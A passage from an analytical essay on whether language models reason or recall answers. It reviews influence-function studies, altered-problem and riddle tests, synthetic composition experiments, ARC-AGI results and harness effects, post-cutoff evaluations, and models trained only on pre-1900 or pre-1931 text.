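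The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% contained one, while an ordinary keyword search found them every time. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact, and the best method reached 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia. Most of the others were still related to the question. With K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, 66% of the top ten for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one part, such as Paris without France.

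The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and the researchers did not test reasoning. But the results make it harder to infer anything from an answer's absence, because the sentences a model had learned a fact from were often missing from the top ten. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500, which makes an answer more likely to appear, but their model was much larger and they searched only a sample of its training data.

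Sindlinger and colleagues also provide some support for testing the calculated steps separately. For two of their four grammatical constructions, they could find the relevant training sentences only by subtracting the influence on a nearly identical incorrect sentence from the influence on the correct one. They cite a similar finding by Kowal and colleagues (2026) that the usual measure picks out examples related to general concepts in a question instead of the specific trait under study.

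Influence functions seem to find relevant documents on average, but their rankings are not reliable enough to establish where a particular answer came from. This makes what Ruis and colleagues found, such as the slope formulas that recur across questions, stronger evidence for their argument than what they did not find.

### Influence in models trained on worked solutions

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applies influence functions to fine-tuning, the stage that Ruis and colleagues left out. The training data are chains of thought from a stronger model, and the paper measures the influence of whole examples, passages within them and single tokens.

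Difficult mathematics problems helped the models with both mathematics and programming, while easy programming tasks helped most with programming. Passages in which the stronger model explored alternatives also helped in both subjects. The most influential tokens for mathematics were logical connectors in ordinary language, and those for programming were elements of syntax.

A mathematics problem is unlikely to contain the answer to a programming task, so its influence there has to come from something more general, perhaps a way of approaching problems or a style of writing that gives the model more steps to work with. Ruis and colleagues found no such effect between their tasks. Documents that helped with linear equations did not generally help with slopes. The two results don't conflict, because Ruis and colleagues studied pretraining and short school problems, while the influence of mathematics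 on programming was found in fine-tuning on long solutions.

The 2025 study also used its rankings to change the training data. When it emphasized difficult mathematics and easy programming tasks, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 10% to 20% on AIME24, a mathematics competition, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming test. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the first gain is about three problems. This is some evidence that the rankings were useful, but not that they identified the source of any particular solution. The study also did not repeat the comparison between factual and reasoning questions.

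### Old procedures and new answers

If Ruis and colleagues are right, their result is evidence that the model uses learned procedures rather than stored answers. It therefore mainly concerns the requirement that the answer be new. On the evidential reading, influence functions could in principle make up for an answer's lack of novelty by showing that the model did not depend on the documents containing it. This would not help on the constitutive reading, because the answer would still be in the training data.

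The result does not show that the models met any of the stronger requirements. The researchers did not check whether each problem was new. The slope documents already combine the subtractions with the division, so the models did not have to discover that combination. The procedure was not new either, and someone who thinks reasoning requires a new procedure could cite the same JavaScript function as evidence that the models were not reasoning.

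Ruis and colleagues conclude only that the hypothesis of approximate retrieval "is not always true", and they expect models to memorize answers that occur too often in the data. They use "approximate retrieval" to mean recalling the results of intermediate steps. Kambhampati uses the term more broadly, and he could reply that a model that reproduces the slope formula has retrieved the formula too.

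That seems a fair description of the formula, but to find the slope of the line through (94, 62) and (95, 19), the 35B model also had to put four numbers in the right places and calculate (19 − 62) / (95 − 94) = −43. The formula is the same for every pair of points, so recalling it isn't enough to get −43. The model must have either worked out the subtraction or recalled it separately, and we can't determine which from an influence score for the whole solution.

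## What altered problems and fully known training sets show

Another way to find out whether a model recalled an answer is to change the problem so that the recalled answer becomes wrong. A model that remembers that (7 - 4) * 7 is 21 may still write 21 when the last 7 is changed to an 8, while a model that works the problem out should write 24. The test only requires asking the model questions, so outsiders can run it on models whose developers publish neither the weights nor the training data.

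Some researchers instead write the relevant training data themselves, so they know exactly what is new about each test problem. These experiments use smaller models, so it is unclear how well the results apply to large ones.

### What different changes test

Suppose a model has stored a problem that asks how much Tom earns if he has 7 apples, eats 4 and sells the rest for 7 cents each. Changing Tom to Ana leaves the answer at 21 cents. A model might fail after this change if it had tied the answer to the exact wording, but it would still recall the answer if it had tied it to the problem's meaning. Success after a change of names therefore rules out only recall that depends on the exact wording.

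Changing a number is more informative, because recall then produces a wrong answer while the same procedure still produces the right one. Adding an irrelevant clause, such as "two of the apples were small", leaves the answer at 21 but tests whether the model can decide what to ignore. School problems seldom contain numbers that the solution doesn't need, so a model that has learned to use every number might subtract the two small apples as well and answer 7. That would be a mistake in reasoning rather than a sign of recall.

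*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, such as addition in base 9, and they generally did worse. For GSM1k (2024), people wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading ones showed little difference. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) varied the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and, in one version, added an irrelevant clause, which reduced performance the most. The models in all these studies are now several generations old.

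Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested whether models still give the old answer after a number in the problem changes. They used three models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, that had learned to write chains of thought from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The researchers chose grade-school problems that a model could solve in at least one of ten attempts without writing any steps, since recall is most plausible there. They then changed one number in each problem.

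Without written steps, the largest model gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of the altered English problems. When it could write out its reasoning, this fell to 20%. An automatic check found that the old answer was still correct for about 10% of the altered problems, so a perfect solver would also have given it on roughly that many. A model that was guessing could also have given the old answer by chance in one of its ten attempts.

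The researchers treat these percentages as an upper bound on memorization, but that holds only if a model handles both versions of a problem in the same way. A model could recall the answer to the original and work out the altered version, for which it has no stored answer, just as a person who knows 12 × 12 by heart might work out 12 × 13. The test is fairly good evidence that these models can often solve such problems without a stored answer, but it doesn't show that they solved the originals that way.

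The largest model also solved 81% of paraphrased English problems without written steps and 99% with them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence against pattern-matching on the wording. That is fair, but a model that had stored the answers by meaning would also pass this test.

### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, ran a similar test on stronger models. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is possible without any trick.

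Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times. The researchers prompted them for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and report that no response used an extended thinking mode. Another model scored the responses, and its scores agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 240. The main scoring also accepted unexpected answers if they were logically valid. For comparison, 100 adults each answered three genuine and three altered riddles, with no time limit.

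To find out which genuine riddles the models had memorized, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each riddle's words and had them complete the rest. The table shows each model's accuracy and the share of riddles it completed almost exactly, both in percent.

| | Riddles completed almost exactly | Accuracy on genuine riddles | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
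| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| People | not tested | 50.5 | 80.5 |

On average, the models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. When they got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time. People did better on the altered riddles, and 57.6% of their mistakes on the genuine ones came from taking the question literally.

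Across nine models, the rank correlation between almost exact completion and accuracy on genuine riddles was .88. This is limited evidence of retrieval because the sample is small and more capable models might both store more text and be better at riddles. A second analysis avoids much of this problem by comparing individual riddles. The more closely a model could complete a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the genuine version and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. An increase of one standard deviation in the completion score multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for genuine riddles and by 0.76 for altered ones. For an altered riddle that a model had a 50% chance of solving, that means a drop to about 43%. General ability should help with both versions, so the opposite effects are good evidence that stored riddles interfered with solving the altered ones.

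Still, a model that has memorized a riddle need not rely on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same number of riddles almost word for word, but their accuracy on the altered versions differed by more than 50 points.

The comparison with humans is not entirely fair, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, while the models evidently knew many of the riddles. Someone who has told the riddle about the horse called Sunday for years might also give the original answer to an altered version. A better comparison would include people who had memorized the originals, especially since familiar content also affects how people reason.

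### Why an altered problem can go wrong

The riddle results also depend on how a model interprets the question. "How is this possible?" is an odd thing to ask about an ordinary stay in town, and a model might treat it as a misquoted riddle. Fascendini and colleagues consider the related objection that it is rational to expect a trick in anything that looks like a riddle, and reply that the models still failed to check whether the content called for one. That is a good reply if the models overlooked the change, but it doesn't cover a model that detected the change and treated it as a typing mistake. A one-sentence explanation may not show which of these happened.

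The riddle experiment also banned longer working, so its results may overstate how often these models would return to the old answer if they could write more. In the experiment with school problems, models did so less often when they could write out their reasoning.

Several causes can produce the same drop in accuracy. For example, suppose a model has stored "(7 - 4) * 7 = 21" and a researcher asks it for 9 - 4 * 7. The correct answer is −19, because multiplication comes first when there are no brackets.

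| Possible cause | Likely wrong answer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the stored answer | 21 | See whether 21 also comes back after other changes to the numbers |
| It has learned a narrow procedure, "subtract, then multiply" | 35 | Try other unfamiliar problems without brackets |
| It assumes the user forgot the brackets | 35 | Tell it that the wording is deliberate |
| It finds the arithmetic harder because the result is negative | 19, −18 or another near miss | Compare with new problems of equal difficulty |

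A drop in accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these causes, so a study should also report the wrong answers. Even the old answer isn't proof of recall. If the researcher had only removed the brackets, leaving 7 - 4 * 7, the narrow procedure would also have produced 21.

### Models that have seen only two operations

To find out whether a model has learned a narrow procedure, it helps to know everything it learned from. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, 2025) therefore trained models from scratch on strings of letters. They used two main operations, which I will call "substitute" and "move". Substitute replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Move puts the first letter at the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem listed two operations to apply in order, and the model wrote out its working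 before the answer.

The models solved every problem that used a combination of operations from their training data. In one experiment, the models trained on "substitute, substitute", "substitute, move" and "move, substitute", and were then tested on "move, move". Accuracy fell to 0.01%, even though both operations had appeared in training and only the combination was new. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution.

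The details suggest that the models learned a shortcut. On "move, move", their written reasoning was always correct, but the final answer almost never was. Every training problem that began with "move" continued with "substitute", so a model could get all of them right without reading the second instruction. A model that had learned to do this would carry out the first step of "move, move" correctly and then go wrong. The researchers also write that the models fall back on the most similar combination they have seen. The training data contained only two operations and three combinations, so it did little to favor a more general rule.

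A right answer to a new combination can also mislead. In another test, models trained only on "substitute, move" answered every "move, substitute" problem correctly, but their written steps were always wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could apply them in the familiar order and still reach the right answer.

The models quickly learned the new combination they had failed on when fine-tuned on data in which about 15 in every 100,000 examples showed it. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models rely on similar patterns in the training data. The result also fits with the models already having most of the procedure and needing only a few examples to correct the shortcut.

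The paper also offers a theorem that bounds the error on a test. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples and B is the largest possible error on one problem. Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to the same set of problems. If the test consists entirely of combinations that cannot occur in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. But the error can never exceed B, so the theorem is then consistent with anything from perfect generalization to complete failure, and it does not explain why the models failed on "move, move".

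### Learning to combine known steps

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* tests the same kind of novelty with more operations and a different training method. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 25 functions that transform a string, for example by reordering or filtering its characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the definitions and collected its correct worked solutions. Then they fine-tuned the model on those solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to learn what each function did.

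In the next stage, the model was trained on problems that used some of the functions, and the researchers tested it on combinations of the others. It had already learned each of those other functions but had never been trained to combine them. The table gives the accuracy in percent for three training methods at this stage.

| Training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
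| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |

The model trained with reinforcement learning on pairs of functions had learned something that worked on pairs it had never practiced and, to some extent, on three functions in a row. Errors on single functions don't fully explain the lower score on three. If they were the only cause of error, 64% on two functions would imply about 80% on each function and about 51% on three, but the model scored 27%.

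The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic steps separately, but had never practiced combining them, rose to 35% accuracy on one level of multi-step Countdown problems.

This is good evidence that a model can solve problems that require a new combination, but weaker evidence of a new procedure. The model had already practiced working out the inner function and passing the result to the outer one, with different functions. Its pretraining data very likely also included nested functions in computer code. Yuan and colleagues call the result a new skill because the model could hardly solve such problems before. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it sets a lower bar than requiring a new procedure.

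They also suggest why OMEGA found so little transfer to problems that combine skills. Sun and colleagues trained on the skills separately, often reaching more than 69% on each, so nothing in the training rewarded using them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

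In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning selects and improves strategies a model already has. They saw no new ones appear. Their 1.5-billion-weight model did arithmetic in which scrambled labels stood for the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, which is easiest to find by working forward. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backward.

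The researchers first fine-tuned the model to work forward, backward, or both, then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. Accuracy leveled off at about 60% with only the forward strategy and about 50% with only the backward one. With both, it reached at least 95%, because the model learned which strategy suited which problem. Models fine-tuned on only one strategy did not develop the other, even though it would have raised their reward.

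The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw models get better at chaining steps together, but they classify this as improving an old strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call it learning a new skill. The choice between these labels depends on which steps count as basic, the difficulty raised earlier. By the definitions used here, both results are consistent with a model learning to combine known procedures, and neither shows a model inventing a new one. Training a small model for 500 to 1,000 steps also doesn't show that reinforcement learning never produces a new procedure.

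A model's ability to combine steps can still be narrow. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, analyzed Countdown solutions by structure. Models learned to solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on and with structures they had never seen. But they remained unreliable on expressions such as a - (b / (c - d)), where each operation needs the result of the one to its right, and did better on balanced ones such as (a + b) * (c - d). Conclusions about whether the models can combine steps would therefore depend on which type of expression the test mostly used.

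### Pretraining on rules instead of text

Training data can also help a model even when nothing in it resembles the test problems. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pretrained very small models on sequences generated by simple rules. Some were nested brackets such as ([{}]), and others required the model to repeat its input or remove duplicates. They then fine-tuned the models on tasks such as addition, sorting and finding an item in a long sequence.

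Different rules helped with different tasks. Pretraining on nested brackets, for example, made models better at finding an item, perhaps because matching a closing bracket requires remembering the opening one. For multiplication, pretraining on suitable rules worked better than pretraining on web pages. The rule-generated sequences contained no multiplication problems, so the advantage cannot have come from memorized products.

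The researchers also transferred parts of the trained networks separately. When they transferred all the weights from a model pretrained to repeat its input, the resulting model scored 18.8% on finding an item after fine-tuning. When they transferred only the attention layers, it scored 99.0%. Apparently, the attention layers had learned a general way of looking things up, while other layers had learned behavior specific to the original task.

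The experiment shows that earlier training can make a method easier to learn. Someone who searched the pretraining data for similar problems would miss this influence. The experiment doesn't show that practice with brackets alone teaches a model to find items or multiply, because every model was then fine-tuned on the task itself.

### How far small models can stand for large ones

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern of failure in models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and similar trends when they fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion. More weights alone do not seem to fix the problem. But all of these models learned the task from equally narrow data, while a large commercial model's training data also includes many examples of one method using the result of another.

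*Composition-RL* (2026) gives some idea of what broader training does. It joins mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. After ordinary reinforcement learning without joined problems, models with 4 to 30 billion weights scored between 40% and 70% on chains of three. Training on chains of two raised the scores to between 69% and 80%. So models of this size can do at least some combining without practice on joined problems, unlike the models that had seen only two operations.

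A small model's success is better evidence about large models than its failure is. If a model with 8 billion weights can learn to combine functions it has never used together, there is little reason to think larger models of the same kind cannot. The failure on "move, move" mainly shows what a model learns from three combinations of two operations.

Researchers are less certain about what is new to more realistic models. Zhao and colleagues knew every string their small models had trained on. Yuan and colleagues knew that their function names were new to Llama, but not which similar operations had appeared in its pretraining data.

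## Tests made of tasks the model cannot have seen

Outsiders can't see what the leading commercial models trained on, but they can design tests whose answers are unlikely to be in the training data. They can invent tasks and keep them secret, or use problems written after the model's knowledge cutoff. Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself.

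### Invented puzzles

In an ARC task, the solver sees a few pairs of grids made of colored cells. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid might show a shape beside a gray line, and the second might show the shape's mirror image on the other side of the line, in a color that depends on how many cells the shape has. The answer counts only if every cell is right. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to color a ten-by-ten grid with ten colors, so a solver practically never succeeds by luck.

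ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. It publishes some tasks for practice and hides the rest. It uses the fully private tasks in a competition where programs run without internet access. Commercial models run on their companies' computers, where a company could in principle record the tasks, so ARC Prize tests these models on a separate, semi-private set.

If the hidden tasks stay hidden, the problems and their answers are new. The combination of steps is probably new in many tasks too, though outsiders can't check this. The steps are meant to be familiar. The tasks require only what their designers call core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that people can solve them without training. Even a perfect score would therefore not satisfy someone who thinks reasoning requires a new procedure.

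Language models did badly on the original ARC tasks for years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. He had described earlier models as stores of small programs that a prompt fetches and runs. He thought they could not recombine these programs into a new one for an unfamiliar task, and he concluded that o3 could. He suspected that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, but OpenAI had not published its method. He wrote that o3 was not yet artificial general intelligence, since it still failed some very easy tasks.

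OpenAI had used 75% of the public training tasks to train the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested. This training can't have given the model the hidden answers, but it gave the model practice with the format and the kinds of rules that ARC tasks use.

ARC Prize came to see such practice as a bigger problem. Its analysis of the 2025 results, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, describes a task that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received as a grid of digits. The model named the colors that ARC assigns to those digits, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colors. ARC Prize inferred that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. It concluded that a model can overfit to a test even if the hidden tasks never leak, provided they are similar enough to the public ones. It also concluded that this was happening with its first two tests, but it did not know how much this raised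 the scores.

The second of these tests, ARC-AGI-2, has harder rules. The best score was 3.0% in May 2025. At the end of that year, the top commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. By July 2026 the best verified score was 92.5%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November.

Models can't get such scores by recalling answers, unless the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the scores are weaker evidence that a model can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem, because developers had a year to train on similar puzzles. A hidden task may be new but routine, like the 10,001st word problem that Nwadike and colleagues describe.

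### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what each action does, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The player can get ideas from remembering a similar game, but still has to test them.

People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released them, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using them. These are some of Astra's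 scores, in percent, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. It also criticizes the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already complained about that score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which says that Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and compress long conversations.

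The adapter does not seem to have given Astra the answers in any form, since keeping a model's earlier reasoning gives it no information about a game beyond what it found out by playing. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's rule that a harness must not contain knowledge about the format of the test, but may use general settings available to every customer. The difference between the harnesses therefore looks like an effect of memory within a game. If so, the low scores earlier in 2026 were poor evidence that models can't cope with novelty, because some models may have worked out a rule and then lost it.

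Astra recorded the state of each game in a compact notation of its own, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned change to one of the mechanisms. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected even winning models to need much more exploration than people, and says this is still true of brute-force methods.

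By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) calls this the first perfect score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%. These figures may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses.

ARC Prize's results also show that a model can do well on the puzzles and badly on the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the first and 5.8% on the second. These models may have learned to solve grid puzzles without getting much better at unfamiliar tasks in general. But the games also take many more steps, and the harness may have lowered these models' scores, as it did Sol's. The strongest models now do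 well on both tests, so the gap doesn't reflect a general limit of language models.

ARC Prize describes Astra's result as meaningful progress toward generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. The earlier worry about practice also applies, because developers can build thousands of similar games and train on them. However, the model would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game, so the high scores are good evidence that it is not retrieving whole solutions.

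### Problems dated after the knowledge cutoff

It takes less work to use problems that people are writing anyway, such as exams and programming contests, than to invent tasks and keep them hidden. Researchers can then compare a model's accuracy on problems published before and after its knowledge cutoff. Accuracy should drop at the cutoff if the model relied on stored answers, but stay about the same if it worked them out, provided that the newer problems are no harder.

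Cui (2026) applied this method to scientific research in *InquiTree*, which turns 30 neuroscience papers into interactive exercises. The model is told a paper's general topic and proposes a subtopic to investigate. If the proposal is close enough to one in the paper, the model designs a study, reads the paper's result and decides what to do next. Otherwise, it gets up to four hints, the last of which reveals the subtopic. At the end, the model states its conclusions. Each of the paper's conclusions earns 1, 0.6 or 0 points, depending on how fully the model recovered it. Those points are then multiplied by the share of the supporting results that the model had uncovered.

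The best model, GPT-5 on low effort, scored 0.295. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training cutoff. Cui concludes that the models' apparent competence comes partly from memory, and that they cannot extrapolate robustly enough for independent discovery.

The drop suggests that memory helped with the older papers. The scoring rewards a model for proposing what the researchers did, so a model that has read the paper has an advantage over one that proposes an equally sensible study. But we can infer little from the drop about how well the models reason on new papers, because a good scientist who hadn't read a paper would also fail to guess many of its subtopics.

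The later papers may also have been harder because they could build on findings published after the cutoff, which a model would lack however well it reasoned. Cui acknowledges that the drop might reflect missing facts or contamination instead of a limit on generalization. Some of the "after" groups were probably very small, since there were only 30 papers and the cutoff was as late as September 2025 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

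Comparing models with different cutoffs can help separate difficulty from exposure. A paper from early 2025 came out after GPT-5's cutoff but before Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude scores 0.30 on papers from 2023 and 0.26 on papers from early 2025, while GPT-5 scores 0.32 and 0.22. Claude could have read both groups, so its drop of 0.04 estimates how much harder the later papers are. GPT-5 dropped by 0.10, and the extra 0.06 may be due to not having read the later papers. This assumes that the later papers are equally hard for both models apart from exposure, but it is still better than comparing each model only with itself.

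### Why a new date does not guarantee a new problem

A publication date after the training cutoff shows at most that one document is missing from the training data, and the same content may have appeared earlier. Neuroscientists often post a preprint long before a journal publishes the paper, so a paper dated 2025 may have been online in 2023. A contest problem can be an old exercise with a new story. Spiesberger and colleagues found with CodeForces that training data can contain many problems that need the same algorithm as a test problem.

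The cutoff date can also be uncertain. Many companies do not disclose exactly when their data ends or what they used for fine-tuning, as Cui notes, so a model may have been trained on material from after its official cutoff.

Quiz questions that appear after a model's training cutoff can be almost as easy for it as older ones. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested models on clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights answered 67% of all 529,939 clues and 65% of the 8,950 that aired after its cutoff. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 96% of 300 clues sampled from the whole set and 95% of 300 sampled from later ones. Noever and McKee conclude that the models rely on transferable knowledge rather than memories of particular clues.

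That seems right for the Qwen model, but the newer clues are mostly about old facts. A clue written in 2025 about the capital of an ancient kingdom is a new sentence whose answer the model could have learned from thousands of pages. The small gap therefore shows only that the model can recall facts when the wording is unfamiliar.

The result for Opus 4.8 is weaker still. Noever and McKee counted clues from 2025 onward as new, as they had for the Qwen model. Cui gives September 2025 as the cutoff for an older Claude model, so many of these clues probably aired before Opus 4.8's cutoff.

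The comparison is therefore more informative when it finds a large drop than when it finds none. Even then, testers have to rule out the possibility that the newer problems were harder or required facts the model lacked. They also have to search for older versions of each problem to check that it is new. A recent date alone doesn't guarantee that a problem requires a new combination of steps, let alone a new procedure.

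### Models trained only on old text

If a model learns only from text written before a cutoff date, testers can ask it to work out a discovery made later. They know the right answer and that no one had written it down before the cutoff. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried this with GPT-1900. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion weights and learned from about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text.

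Hla trained the model further on physics texts and then used reinforcement learning on observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. Light can knock electrons out of a metal, but below a certain frequency it knocks out none, however bright it is. The wave theory of light predicts that light of any frequency will work if it is bright enough. Einstein explained the effect in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets, each with an energy proportional to the light's frequency.

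The model had to reason about why the physics it knew failed in such cases. One version, described in Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and he calls it an early milestone. The score is hard to interpret as evidence of discovery, because a model could explain why the wave theory fails without coming up with the idea of energy packets. The model was also helped by having the observations chosen for it, while physicists in 1900 had to find out for themselves which of many puzzles pointed to a new theory.

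Keeping later knowledge out of a model is hard. Hla notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard version of the model had seen some data from after 1900, so he trained a stricter version from scratch and filtered its physics texts for anachronisms. But *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which he describes as the foundation for the physics reasoning models, had been trained on physics texts dated up to 1905. Max Planck introduced packets of energy in December 1900 to explain the radiation of hot bodies, another of the observations on which Hla trained the model. If the texts included Planck's work, a correct explanation of this radiation would not be new. Reinforcement learning can also leak later knowledge, since whoever scores the model's attempts may reward answers that sound like modern physics.

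*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie, a larger model of this kind with 13 billion weights. Willison (2026) reports that it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. For the chat version, the team took example questions and answers from reference works of the period, which avoids teaching the model modern knowledge at that stage.

Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to talkie, based on the probability it gave to the text. They report that surprise increased after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. If a lot of later text had leaked into the training data, later events should not have been so surprising, but this check could miss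 a small leak about one discovery.

Such a model could also learn something invented after its training data was written. No text from before 1931 contains Python, so talkie could not retrieve a Python program from its training data. If someone put a few examples of the language in the prompt and talkie wrote a different working program, it would have had to learn at least part of the notation from the prompt. The program's method might still be old, because people described algorithms long before electronic computers existed.

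Old-text models are much weaker than current ones, partly because so little old text survives in digital form. Olmo 3 trained on about 270 times as many tokens as GPT-1900 and 23 times as many as talkie. Hla warns that another of his models, *GPT-1964*, is "mostly useless" because it trained too long on newspapers and writes only in their style. If an old-text model fails to discover quantum physics, it may be because the model isn't very capable.

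D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *The Value of Not Knowing* by removing a single topic from modern training data. They trained models with about a billion weights from scratch without texts on, for example, dental hygiene or vaccination, then had them propose ideas on the missing topic. These ideas scored higher for novelty and usefulness than those of models trained on the full data. The study was about creativity, so the models did not have to rediscover anything specific, but the same method could test for rediscovery. A model that had never read about fluoride in toothpaste might still know enough chemistry to propose it. The researchers concede that their keyword filters are imperfect. They also tested a larger model that had learned about the topics and then forgot much of it during further training, so its training data still included them.

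### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of this kind. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says a system that could do this would be AGI.

Deriving general relativity from texts available in 1911 would satisfy stricter novelty requirements than solving an ARC task does. The theory was not in any of those texts, and nobody had combined the ideas it needed in the right way. Many of these ideas were available, including special relativity, the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein's 1907 insight that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. Whether the derivation would count as a new procedure or a new combination depends on which steps one treats as basic.

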